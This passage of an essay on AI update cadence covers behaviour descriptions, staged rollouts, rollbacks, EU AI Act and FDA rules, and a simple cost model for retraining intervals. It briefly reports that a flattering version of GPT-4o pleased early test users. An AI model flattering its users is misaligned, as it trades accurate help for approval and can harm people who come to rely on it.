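Explaining a model's changes may be easier than avoiding them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gave people short accounts of where a model tends to fail. In two of three tasks they learned faster when to overrule it, and in two they did better from the start. The paper suggests issuing new descriptions with each update. That would restore the gap by shortening the time people take to adapt, although the paper didn't test this on an actual update.

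### Staged releases and rollbacks

A staged rollout gives a new version to a small group first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. A rollback restores the old version if the new one causes problems. Research on adaptive human-AI collaboration proposes ways for systems to adapt, but Moghaddam and Alipour found that it rarely specifies either safeguard or explains how anyone checks an update before it takes effect.

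The paper's own example is a factory aisle that robots share with workers. Each new version of the system runs in the background for comparison with the live one, must pass a test before it is activated, and can still be revoked afterwards. The robot's safety distance follows a fixed rule with minimum holding times, a small, local form of waiting that prevents it from switching rapidly between wide and narrow. The aisle is imaginary, so the example shows how the parts could fit together but not how well they would work.

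A staged rollout catches only problems that appear before the next stage. When OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group, those users seemed to like it. If the harm takes ten weeks to develop and each stage lasts one week, the product will be fully released before anyone can see the harm. Keeping a small group on the old version for several months would help, and that group would also serve as the control needed to estimate response times.

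Rolling back an update restores the earlier model, but it doesn't reverse how people changed while using the newer one. A rollback works well for a bug that users notice at once. It helps less when someone has lost a skill or formed an attachment, and it can act as another incompatible update for people who have already adapted to the newer model.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European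 Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The article sets no minimum time between updates and doesn't require developers to measure how fast users adapt. Its wording clearly covers a credit model that learns from defaults its own ratings helped cause, but a worker who slowly loses a skill may leave no biased output to find. Ordinary video feeds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

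Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each. The guidance also asks makers to tell users that updates may change how the device performs.

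Such a plan could easily include a waiting period or a compatibility test, but a maker can satisfy the guidance without either. Like the readmission system, a device could pass every accuracy test in its plan and still start failing on the patients for whom the doctor trusts it most.

### What a slow system costs

Known errors stay in place while an operator waits to update. If an operator updates monthly, a new spam trick works for about 15 days on average before the filter changes, even if engineers need no time to find a fix. With daily updates, it works for about 12 hours. In some of the problems that Zrnic and colleagues studied, the operator did at least as well when it reacted quickly to people as when it made them react to it.

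A slow system also serves changing users worse. If someone's taste shifts steadily by one clip in a hundred each week and the feed has a response time of ten weeks, about ten clips in every hundred will always be out of date. The right answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the system, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) measures a learner against targets that change over time. An operator that waits until people have settled may end up with an answer that no longer applies.

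*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) weighs the errors of an ageing model against the cost of replacing it. Its method forecasts the accuracy of current and future models and retrains when the expected saving justifies the cost. The method outperformed existing rules on seven datasets. But it assumes the model doesn't affect how the data changes, and its costs include things like computing and staff time but not the effort of users who have to relearn the system.

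Adding that effort gives a rough rule. Suppose a model's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each week since its last update, and each update confuses users enough to add 2.5 points for two weeks, or 5 point-weeks in total. Updating every T weeks then costs, on average,

5/T + 0.05T

points a week, which is lowest at T = 10. If clear explanations cut the confusion to a quarter, the best interval falls to five weeks and the average cost halves. Helping users adapt therefore lets the operator update more often, whereas slowing the machine only trades one kind of error for another.

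Under the same rule, fast adaptation is best when users don't have to relearn anything. The first term then disappears, and the operator should update as often as its engineers can manage safely. This is usually the case when an update fixes a security hole or a wrong fact, or cancels the drift in a brain implant's signals so that the cursor keeps behaving as its user expects. A mail service could therefore retrain its spam filter every hour but rearrange its menus only once a year.
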